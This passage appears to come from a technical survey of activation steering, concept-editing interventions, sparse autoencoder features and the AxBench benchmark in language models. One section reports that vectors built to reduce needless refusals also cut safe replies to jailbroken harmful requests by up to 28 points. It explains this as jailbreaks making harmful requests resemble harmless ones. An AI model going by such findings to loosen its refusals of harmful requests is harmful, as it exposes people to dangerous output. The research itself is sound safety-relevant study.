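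In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text and token position from which they collected activations, a choice most experimenters treat as a detail. They tested 20 target behaviors, such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry or refusing to answer, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used another language model to judge the replies, and counted a reply as a success only if it showed the target behavior and was still readable. The judge's verdicts matched independent labels 87% of the time.

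| Text the model had read | Activation used | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 48% |
| Instruction and question | Average of all tokens | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 25% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average of all tokens | 43% |
| Answer only | Last token | 22% |
| Answer only | Average of all tokens | 20% |

The best activations for making a steering vector came from just before the model started its answer, after it had read an instruction to be angry. Angry text on its own was the worst source. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text it has already produced is a poorer guide.

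Simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word allow a cleaner test, because the task is finished once the model has written "small" in reply to "big". On these tasks, activations from just before the answer steered far better than an average that included the finished answer. But a model halfway through an angry reply is still about to write more angry words, which would explain why averaging over a whole exchange works fairly well in the table.

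The rates in the table are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a user would get with settings fixed in advance. But when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, the best source in the table still beat the average over answer-only text by 20 to 29 points in each model.

They also improved the vectors. An activation from just before an answer reflects the user's question and the chat format as well as the instruction, so they ran the same ending without the instruction and subtracted that activation. With simple averaging, this method succeeded 86% of the time in Gemma and 55% in Llama, up from 60% and 35% with the usual method of subtracting examples that lack the target behaviour.

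Contrastive activation addition reads the activation at the answer letter, after the answer has appeared. This is closest to the third row of the table, though the match is loose because Ye and colleagues used full written answers, not single letters. Some of the weak steerability that Tan and colleagues measured may still come from this choice of position and not from a general limit of steering vectors. Anyone who wants to reproduce a vector also needs to know where its activations were read.

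### Matching the size of the disturbance

A vector that reliably changes sycophancy may not represent sycophancy, so researchers compare it with control directions, usually random vectors of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain why this test is too easy to pass and try to build a stricter one. They preregistered their audit, fixing the tests and pass marks before seeing the results.

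The first objection is to matching the random vector's length to the steering vector's. A model's later layers are very sensitive to some directions and barely respond to others. If the steering vector lies along a sensitive direction and the random vector doesn't, the steering vector will disturb the model more even though the two are the same length.

Luo and colleagues instead match how much each vector changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

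KL = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the probability of a token without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and steering shifts them to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until its average divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the sycophancy scores.

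For small strengths, the relation between strength and divergence is roughly

KL ≈ ½ × c² × s

where c is the strength and s is the model's sensitivity to that direction. Suppose s is 4 for the steering vector and 1 for a random vector. At a strength of 0.2, the steering vector has a divergence of 0.08 and the random one only 0.02. Doubling the random vector's strength to 0.4 brings it up to 0.08, and the comparison becomes fair. It is fair only for the neutral prompts used in the matching, however, since a direction could still disturb other prompts more.

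### Three families of control directions

The main audit tested an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The researchers compared it with 960 control directions, 320 from each of three families:

- **Random directions** have numbers drawn independently at random, so they can point anywhere.
- **Directions from the main subspace** are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They resemble ordinary activity in the model more closely.
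- **Scrambled-label directions** come from the same pairs of answers as the steering vector. For each pair, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the subtraction, which should destroy the consistent link with sycophancy.

Purely random directions are a weak comparison because activations have thousands of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so a random control is almost always nearly at right angles to the steering vector. A steering vector that beats this control is better than unrelated directions, but it may not be better than a related one, such as a direction for disagreeing with people.

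Steering in a random direction can also change a model's score. In this audit, random directions moved the anti-sycophancy score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's 4.23. Someone comparing the vector only with an unsteered model would have attributed all 4.23 to the concept. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested a different behaviour with a single random direction, which lowered the score by about 7 percentage points at high strengths. The steering vectors still had clear effects in both directions relative to this control.

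To pass the full gate, the steering vector had to beat all three families on two measures, at a significance level of 1% after correction for multiple tests. One was the average effect over 128 questions. The other was the seventh-smallest effect, which shows how the vector performs on roughly the worst 5% of questions. The results for the average effect were:

| Control family | 95% of controls scored below | Controls that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value | Result |
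|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

The vector narrowly failed the comparison with scrambled labels. Its performance on the worst questions failed the comparison with all three families. The seventh-smallest effect was −1.50, so the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. These are more anti-steerable inputs, which the average effect of 4.23 conceals.

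Luo and colleagues tested whether any vector could pass this strict gate. Vectors that make a model continue English text in French passed in full, including the part about the worst questions, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The gate can therefore be passed, at least for an effect as distinct as a change of language. But these results depend on the assumption that the two answers in a pair would be interchangeable if not for the concept, and none of the vectors still passed when a further check relaxed this assumption slightly.

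The failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers did not establish how good a vector has to be to pass the test on the worst questions, so a useful vector might fail it. They describe the result as a failure to show that the effect is specific, so the effect may still be specific.

### Why scrambled labels don't remove the concept

Reversing half the pairs at random makes the concept's contribution shrink as the number of pairs grows. Everything else shrinks at the same rate, so the concept does not cancel out relative to the rest.

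Suppose every difference h⁺ − h⁻ has a part of length 3 along a shared direction, that of the steering vector, and a part of length 4 in a direction unrelated to those of the other pairs. A coin toss then decides the sign of each of 100 differences. The tosses might give 55 heads and 45 tails, which leaves a net 10 pairs out of 100, so the shared parts average to a length of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The individual parts also mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about 4/√100 = 0.4. The scrambled vector then has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and its cosine with the original is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

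With 10,000 pairs, the two parts would typically shrink to 0.03 and 0.04. The cosine would still be 0.6, or −0.6 if the tosses came out the other way. The scrambled vector is now very short, but matching the divergence scales it back up to full strength, so more data doesn't help.

Luo and colleagues derive the general rule. The typical size of the cosine is approximately

A = (typical length of a pair's difference along the steering vector) / (typical length of the whole difference)

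which is 3/5 in the example. For the real vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. A quarter of the scrambled-label directions had a cosine above 0.5. The four that beat the steering vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close to being copies of it.

This changes what the failed test means. A slightly altered copy of the vector did a little better than the vector, which is no evidence that some unrelated concept would work too. It does show that many directions have much the same effect, as the results for all 960 controls confirm:

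| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the vector itself) | 4.23 | 100% |

The effect depends on direction, because opposite directions have opposite effects. But a direction whose cosine with the original vector is 0.3, which puts it more than 70 degrees away, still produces nearly three quarters of the effect. Finding a vector that works well therefore doesn't mean finding the one direction for the concept. Luo and colleagues made these measurements after the preregistered tests. The table covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the effect may fall off faster with angle for other vectors.

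Other controlled comparisons are more favourable. Raj reports that his vectors substantially outperformed random, scrambled-label and divergence-matched directions across four models. This is compatible with the failure in Qwen3-14B, where the vector also beat 316 of the 320 scrambled-label directions and missed only a very demanding pass mark. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* shows that a vector for a particular task can look specific when compared only with a random direction, yet score lower than more structured controls. In a Qwen model, the vector had an effect of 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.18 for a random direction and between 0.61 and 0.67 for three more structured controls. In a Llama model, the vector scored 0.82, and no control of equal length exceeded 0.09.

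### Correcting errors or contradicting the user

Control directions can't establish what a steering vector represents if the behaviour score is ambiguous. An anti-sycophancy vector should make a model correct users who are wrong, but a vector that makes the model disagree with everyone would do the same. Luo and colleagues distinguished the two using 64 facts, each with one version where the user states the fact correctly and another where the user gets it wrong.

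The tests covered two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four cases the vector raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the number a typical steering paper would report. In three of the four it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like contrariness than honesty. The exception was Qwen3-14B under one of the two scoring methods. Even there, the model's accuracy with mistaken users didn't improve, because the changes in score were rarely large enough to change the answer. Accuracy fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%.

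Three human raters also judged the models' free-text replies. By their ratings, the vector raised the share of DeepSeek's replies that stated the correct fact to a mistaken user by 17 percentage points, without a significant loss when the user was right. Qwen's replies improved by less than 2 points, even though Qwen had done better on the scores. Neither result is precise, because the test used 64 facts and very short replies, but a team that plans to use a vector in conversation should test it in conversation.

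### When conditions change

A steering vector can change only the target behaviour on ordinary inputs but affect other behaviours on unusual ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three things that steering should preserve. The first is general ability, such as fluency and mathematics. The second is closely related behaviour. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. The third is that related behaviour under harder conditions, such as when a harmful request comes with a jailbreak.

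They tested five ways of making a vector on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the averaged-difference method, which is the closest to contrastive activation addition:

| Aim of the vector | What the researchers measured | Without steering | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | 84% | +8 points |
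| | Safe replies to harmful requests | 97% | −4 points |
| | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55% | −28 points |
| More reliance on supplied text | Answers that follow a text contradicting the model's memory | 35% | +17 points |
| | Correct answers with no text | 49% | −1 point |
| | Correct answers with an irrelevant text | 46% | −21 points |

In each half of the table, the first two rows show a successful and fairly precise intervention, and most earlier studies would have measured only those rows. The third row shows a large loss. The pattern was similar throughout the study. Steering lowered safety under jailbreaks by 5 to 30 points and accuracy with irrelevant texts by 10 to 25 points, depending on the model and method. It mostly preserved general abilities.

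The researchers also tried to protect the related behaviour by including harmful requests with refusals among the examples used to build the vectors. This made little difference to the losses under jailbreaks. They attribute this to jailbreaks disguising harmful requests, so that their activations are close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones.

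The irrelevant texts fit the same pattern. One question asks who won a basketball championship in 1994, and the misleading text names the 1996 winner. A model steered to trust whatever text it receives will more often give the 1996 winner. In both cases the vector may be working as its makers intended, but on inputs where they would not have wanted that effect. If so, a more accurate vector for the same concept wouldn't solve the problem, and developers would need to apply the vector only when a separate check finds that the request is harmless or the text is relevant.

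Goyal and Daumé compared their steered models only with unsteered ones, so they can't rule out that any disturbance of similar size would weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. This is a real possibility, because Luo and colleagues found that random directions can account for a noticeable part of an effect. Repeating the jailbreak test with random directions matched by KL divergence would show how much of the 28-point loss comes from the vector's direction.

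## Experiments that edit a concept inside the model

A steering vector adds the same amount to an activation whatever the model is representing. Concept intervention makes a stronger assumption, that part of an activation works like a variable in a program. If so, an experimenter can change the variable's value and predict what the edit should do, because later steps of the computation should use the new value in the same way they would have used the old one.

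### Three ways to make the edit

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature levels z, and the decoder turns those levels back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(hE + b₁)

ĥ = zD + b₂

E and D are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ sets low levels to zero. To clamp a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) compute the error, e = h − ĥ, decode the list with that feature's level changed, and add e back.

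Suppose an activation is (5, 3) and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (4, 3), using a formality feature with direction (1, 0) at level 4 and another feature with direction (0, 1) at level 3. The error is (1, 0). Setting the formality feature to zero changes the reconstruction to (0, 3), and adding the error back gives (1, 3). If the error also represented formality, the edit has left a fifth of the formality in place. The method therefore depends on a single feature capturing nearly all of a concept and little else, and on that feature being labeled correctly.

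In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies a variable's value from one run into the other, so they don't have to choose a value themselves. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a model stores the carry as a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. That is wrong for both sums, but it's what someone would get if they forgot to carry when adding 27 and 64.

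The experimenter still has to find the variable. Distributed alignment search, which *RAVEL* (2024) describes, rotates the activation into new coordinates and swaps the first few of them between runs. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers that a proposed algorithm predicts. For one direction v of length one, the swap is

h' = h + (v · h₂ − v · h)v

where h₂ is the activation from the other run. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a way to learn how many coordinates to swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers guess the algorithm first and then look for its variables. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The method assumes that the concept lies along a direction or in a flat subspace, and that the search finds an existing variable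 instead of creating one.

The third kind of edit removes a direction:

h' = h − (v · h)v

Removing a direction v leaves the activation with no component along v, whatever the input was. Setting or swapping a value tests whether a direction can control the answer, while removal tests whether the model can produce the answer without it. The answer might stay the same after removal even though the model normally uses the direction, if the model also stores the concept elsewhere or if later layers compensate for the loss.

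### Whether the next step uses the edited value

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve built a task in which they knew what a successful edit should do. The model reads a sequence of moves and tracks a three-bit state. Each move flips one of two visible bits, so counting the moves is enough to determine them. The third bit is hidden and also depends on the order of the moves. The researchers used two sets of rules for updating the hidden bit, from the groups Q₈ and D₈, which share the same visible moves.

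They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 11,346 examples for each set of rules to write out the full state after every move. That state includes the hidden bit, which is hidden only in the sense that counting moves doesn't reveal it.

Suppose the text now gives the hidden bit as 1. The researchers leave the text alone and edit the activation at that position in layer 12. They take the model's average activation for the same visible state with a hidden bit of 0, subtract the average with a hidden bit of 1, and add the difference, keeping only the part that lies within 16 directions found on separate data. The model then computes the next state. There are three possibilities for the next hidden bit:

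| | Next move leaves the bit alone | Next move flips the bit |
|---|---|---|
| The edit does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The model computes from the edited value, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The edit only pushes the model towards writing 0 | 0 | 0 |

An edit that only influenced the output would look successful in the first column and fail in the second.

On new inputs, the next hidden bit matched the edited value and the next move 80% of the time under the Q₈ rules and 91% under the D₈ rules. The rate was only about 2% for edits to the same number of random directions, or to directions at right angles to the chosen ones. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points under Q₈ and 68 under D₈.

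A copied activation might contain information about what came next in its own run. To check, the researchers copied one from a run where the next move had led to the opposite hidden bit. The model followed the current move 80% of the time under Q₈ and 90% under D₈, and otherwise repeated the result from the other run.

Two comparison models again show that a successful probe proves little. One was the original Qwen model, and the other was trained on the same sequences but wrote only final answers. In both, a probe could read the hidden bit at the edited position with 100% accuracy, because the text there was the bit itself. But after the edit, both models got the next hidden bit right no more often than chance.

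The result also held in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. It was weaker when the Qwen model wrote its own sequence of states instead of continuing a correct one. The edit still worked 90% of the time under D₈, but 66% of the time under Q₈, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance. Both figures exclude runs in which the model had already made a mistake, which made up over half of the runs under Q₈.

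A single direction out of 3,584 carried the variable's full effect under Q₈, and two did under D₈. The computation that updates the variable can be more spread out. Blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect under Q₈, but under D₈ it took blocking four connections to remove 69%.

This is unusually good causal evidence, because Shih and colleagues predicted a different result for each next move and mostly got it. But the case is favourable, because they created the variable by training the model to write it down and chose the rule for updating it. Their edit is close to secretly correcting a word the model has just read. Formality has no comparable rule, so an experimenter can't predict exactly how a more formal internal state should affect the next sentence.

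### Same answer, different computation

Some steering vectors might work the same way, by putting the model into the state it is normally in when it does a task. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced as a way to make a model do a task without asking it to.

To build a vector for translation into Spanish, researchers write prompts with ten solved examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", and scrambled versions that pair the same words wrongly. They then find the attention heads (separate units within an attention block) whose outputs help most when inserted into the model's run on a scrambled prompt. They average those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts, multiply the result by a chosen strength, and add it at the last token of a new scrambled prompt.

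If the vector recreates the model's normal state for the task, copying the activation from a correct prompt at the same place should also work. The vector should still work when its length is at most that of the natural difference between the two activations. The researchers tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. In the table, a value of 1 is the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers.

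| Change made at the last token of a scrambled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activations at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy the correct activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add the function vector at its chosen strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were much larger than the typical difference between activations for correct and scrambled prompts. In Qwen, the vector had a length of 210.8 and the typical difference was 2.74, a ratio of 77. In Llama, the lengths were 20.2 and 0.78, a ratio of 26. The model can therefore give the right answer without passing through the state that normally produces it, at least at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector.

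If a vector restored a normal state, we could use the model's ordinary behaviour to predict what it would do next. We have much less reason to expect this to work when the addition is 77 times the natural size. The ratio of the addition to the natural size would be useful on a data sheet because, unlike α, it has the same meaning for every vector.

The result covers only one task and, in each model, one layer that the researchers had picked because steering worked well there. Copying an activation at one early layer may also fail simply because the scrambled examples are still in the prompt, and later attention blocks can still attend to them. The model's normal state for the task could also form at a later layer or be spread over several tokens.

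Another experiment tested whether the model quickly turns a large added vector into a normal task state. The researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already formed a lasting task state by then, the task-specific effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect unless it was done late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

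They also built a function vector for the Q₈ version of the state-tracking task. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit, so the two methods look fairly similar from their outputs. But the vector's addition was 2.2 times as large, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

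A swap can also give the right answer by an unnatural route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ passes the input on. The network computes h₁ but never uses it. The second number, h₂, could change the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

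An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we swap the second run's value into the first along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the swap formula gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. It changed because the swap used the difference in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero. A researcher would conclude that the network stores its input along this direction, although the network normally doesn't use h₁ and keeps h₂ at zero.

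Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model supplies "Mary", using a signal about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in the feed-forward block of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that block.

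| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Reduction without the part that the next weights ignore | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 47% | 14% | 4% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 128% | 75% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name came out ahead on average. The direction in the feed-forward block lost most of its effect when the researchers dropped the part that couldn't influence the output by itself, as we'd expect of a dormant pathway. Swapping the whole block's activation slightly increased the right name's lead instead. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual stream direction as a real variable, partly because it fits what earlier work had established about how GPT-2 does the task.

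Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that swaps in the feed-forward block changed at most 4.2% of answers, whereas their own studies routinely reach much higher accuracy, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the Alpaca model. They take 4% to mean the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

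Wu and colleagues also argue that a real variable can fail the test. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next weights ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a component that those weights ignore. They remove this component from the direction of h₃, the obvious variable in the tiny network, and calculate that the swap from 1 to 5 then gives only 1.8. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length one, and the swap gives 5 if we rescale it to length one. But rescaling gives 5 for the dormant direction too, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions.

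The GPT-2 results are harder to dismiss. If the feed-forward block normally carried the position signal, swapping the entire block should have had at least some of the intended effect. Comparing a direction with the whole component that contains it is an easy check that doesn't depend on how one defines an illusion.

### Mappings that can fit any network

Distributed alignment search belongs to a broader approach called causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm, on this view, if some mapping pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network so that interventions on both have matching results. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

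- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if an activation identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can recover both inputs, find the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and choose an activation that produces this answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

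Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they applied a flexible nonlinear mapping to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a task like the one with Mary and John. The mapping reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A perfect score therefore doesn't even establish that the network can do what the algorithm does.

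Two results suggest ways to guard against this. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability. The nonlinear mapping scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Testing on new material therefore exposes some bad mappings, just as it exposes prompts that worked only by luck.

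*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach by defining what it means for a network to implement an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of mappings, such as rotations. A rotation was enough to find the expected variables in a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way. The paper also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for nonlinear storage in neural networks is stronger, which would make it risky to permit only linear mappings. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching results under intervention aren't enough to locate each variable in the network.

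The defence also sets three conditions for calling something a representation. It must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be capable of being wrong. The edited bit in the state-tracking task meets all three. The bit is 1 in the text, but the edited activation represents it as 0, and the model gets the next state wrong in the way we would expect from that error.

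Even linear mappings can give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" would lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" to "are". No competent model of English should work this way, but a mapping that rotated the activations of Pythia-1B and then stretched two coordinates made swaps behave as if the model did. The mapping linked a direction that separates men from women to an unrelated direction that changes the verb, a combination the researchers call a parasite feature.

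The carry in addition was a more worrying case, because a researcher might sensibly look for it. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and the same kind of mapping let the researchers lower or raise its answers by ten, as if they had changed the carry. But the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answers. When the researchers removed both directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing random pairs of directions. This suggests that the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable, although the researchers acknowledge that later layers might have compensated.

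The effects on both tasks were much weaker with the usual rotations alone, so the stricter limit offered some protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features are possible with rotations too, though under stricter conditions. They also found a sign of a real variable when they mapped the ordinary rule that plural subjects take plural verbs. Each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form, and the direction that separated the sentences lined up with the one that changed the verb.

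### Features and their names

Sparse autoencoders avoid one of these problems, since nobody trains them to produce a particular answer. But they learn features without labels, so a person or language model has to name each one afterwards. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict which texts activate a feature without showing what the feature does. They also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure.

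Paulo and Belrose found that retraining an autoencoder on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights, can produce different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite them for a related point, that an autoencoder's features may not be a complete list. This matters less to a team that only wants to control a model, because a useful feature stays useful even if another autoencoder lacks it. But these differences limit reproducibility, since other teams can't identify "feature 4,211" without the exact autoencoder it came from. Published sets of autoencoders such as Gemma Scope, which covers Google's Gemma 2 models, let different teams edit the same features.

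In 2024, Anthropic tested whether editing features whose names seemed relevant could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate edits shifted some measures of bias without much harm to the model's general abilities. But the edits also had effects that the features' names didn't suggest. For example, editing a feature that seemed to concern gender bias also changed the model's measured age bias. A developer who chose features by name alone could therefore reduce one bias while increasing another.

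Jørgensen and Hansen have since tried to name features more carefully. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on most posts with that tag and few without it. They then set the feature to a high value in Gemma 2 while the model followed unrelated instructions, and had GPT-4o judge whether the topic appeared naturally in the text. Features chosen this way steered the model much better than earlier tests had suggested, though not as well as prompts.

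This tests a feature's name against the feature's effect on the output, which is stronger evidence than a description of the texts that activate it. However, part of their selection process favoured features that strongly affect the output, and they chose a separate strength for each feature. The judge also rated only the intended topic, fluency and whether the text followed the instruction, so a baseball feature that also made the model write more about men could have received full marks.

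## Benchmarks that compare the methods directly

Most steering experiments test one method on its own set of questions, which is little help to a company choosing between a prompt, a vector and a feature. A benchmark gives every method the same tasks and scoring. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen ways of making a model bring up a concept, and much of the later work on steering responds to its results.

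### How AxBench scores a reply

For each layer it tests, AxBench has 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts are automatically written labels of sparse autoencoder features in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the steering methods can learn from 72 answers from GPT-4o-mini that express it and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

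In the test, the steered model answers ten general instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval. It might have to explain how to bake bread while bringing in the bridge. A language model then judges each reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

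If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent and relevant reply that never mentions the bridge scores 2, 2 and 0, so it gets 0 overall, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A reply that mentions the bridge only weakly but is otherwise good scores 1, 2 and 2, which gives 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5.

A reply without a zero scores at least 1, so a method that averages 0.165 must have scored zero on at least 83% of its replies.

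### Good at detecting, bad at steering

AxBench also tests detection, which means telling texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
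| Prompt | Another model writes an instruction about the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Training learns an edit to the prompt's activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Training learns a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one vector for both steering and detection | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Averaged difference | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
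| Autoencoder feature | The feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates the two kinds of text | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best method for steering, while simple internal methods were best for detection. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. When Wu and colleagues switched to the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, to 0.157. These results again show a gap between association and intervention, this time over hundreds of concepts. A program that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look.

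Prompting's lead grew with the size of the model. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Tuning doesn't explain the lead, because the prompt had no strength to tune. For each internal method and each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions and measured the best one on the other five.

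### Choosing features by what they do

The benchmark took its concepts from the autoencoder features' own labels, which should have given the features an advantage. But Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels, many of them about single words, explain at least part of the features' bad result.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore selects features by their measured effect on the model's output. With this filter, features steered better than any other internal method at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the filtered features at 0.546 for layer 20, up from 0.191 in the original test. Part of this gain may come from an easier test, because a filter that drops ineffective features may also drop their concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*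 (2025) reports further gains on three models from another filter, based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token.

Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels with Stack Exchange tags. With tags from several sites, features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompts still did better. They also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to act on than an automatic description of a feature, so some of the gain came from simpler concepts. On the concept score alone, the gap between features and prompts mostly closed, which suggests the features' remaining weakness was in relevance or fluency.

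Jørgensen and Hansen also chose strengths more carefully, basing each choice on 15 replies. AxBench used five, which is a small sample when most replies score zero. They also say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

They also tested 100 random features with their original labels, and the scores were close to AxBench's low scores. This reproduces the original result, but that result covers only those features with those labels.

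### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, a method that trains each vector to make an answer containing the concept more likely than an ordinary answer to the same instruction. RePS raised the score of a single vector at layer 20 to 0.606 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.892 in Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. In Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion weights, RePS again narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it.

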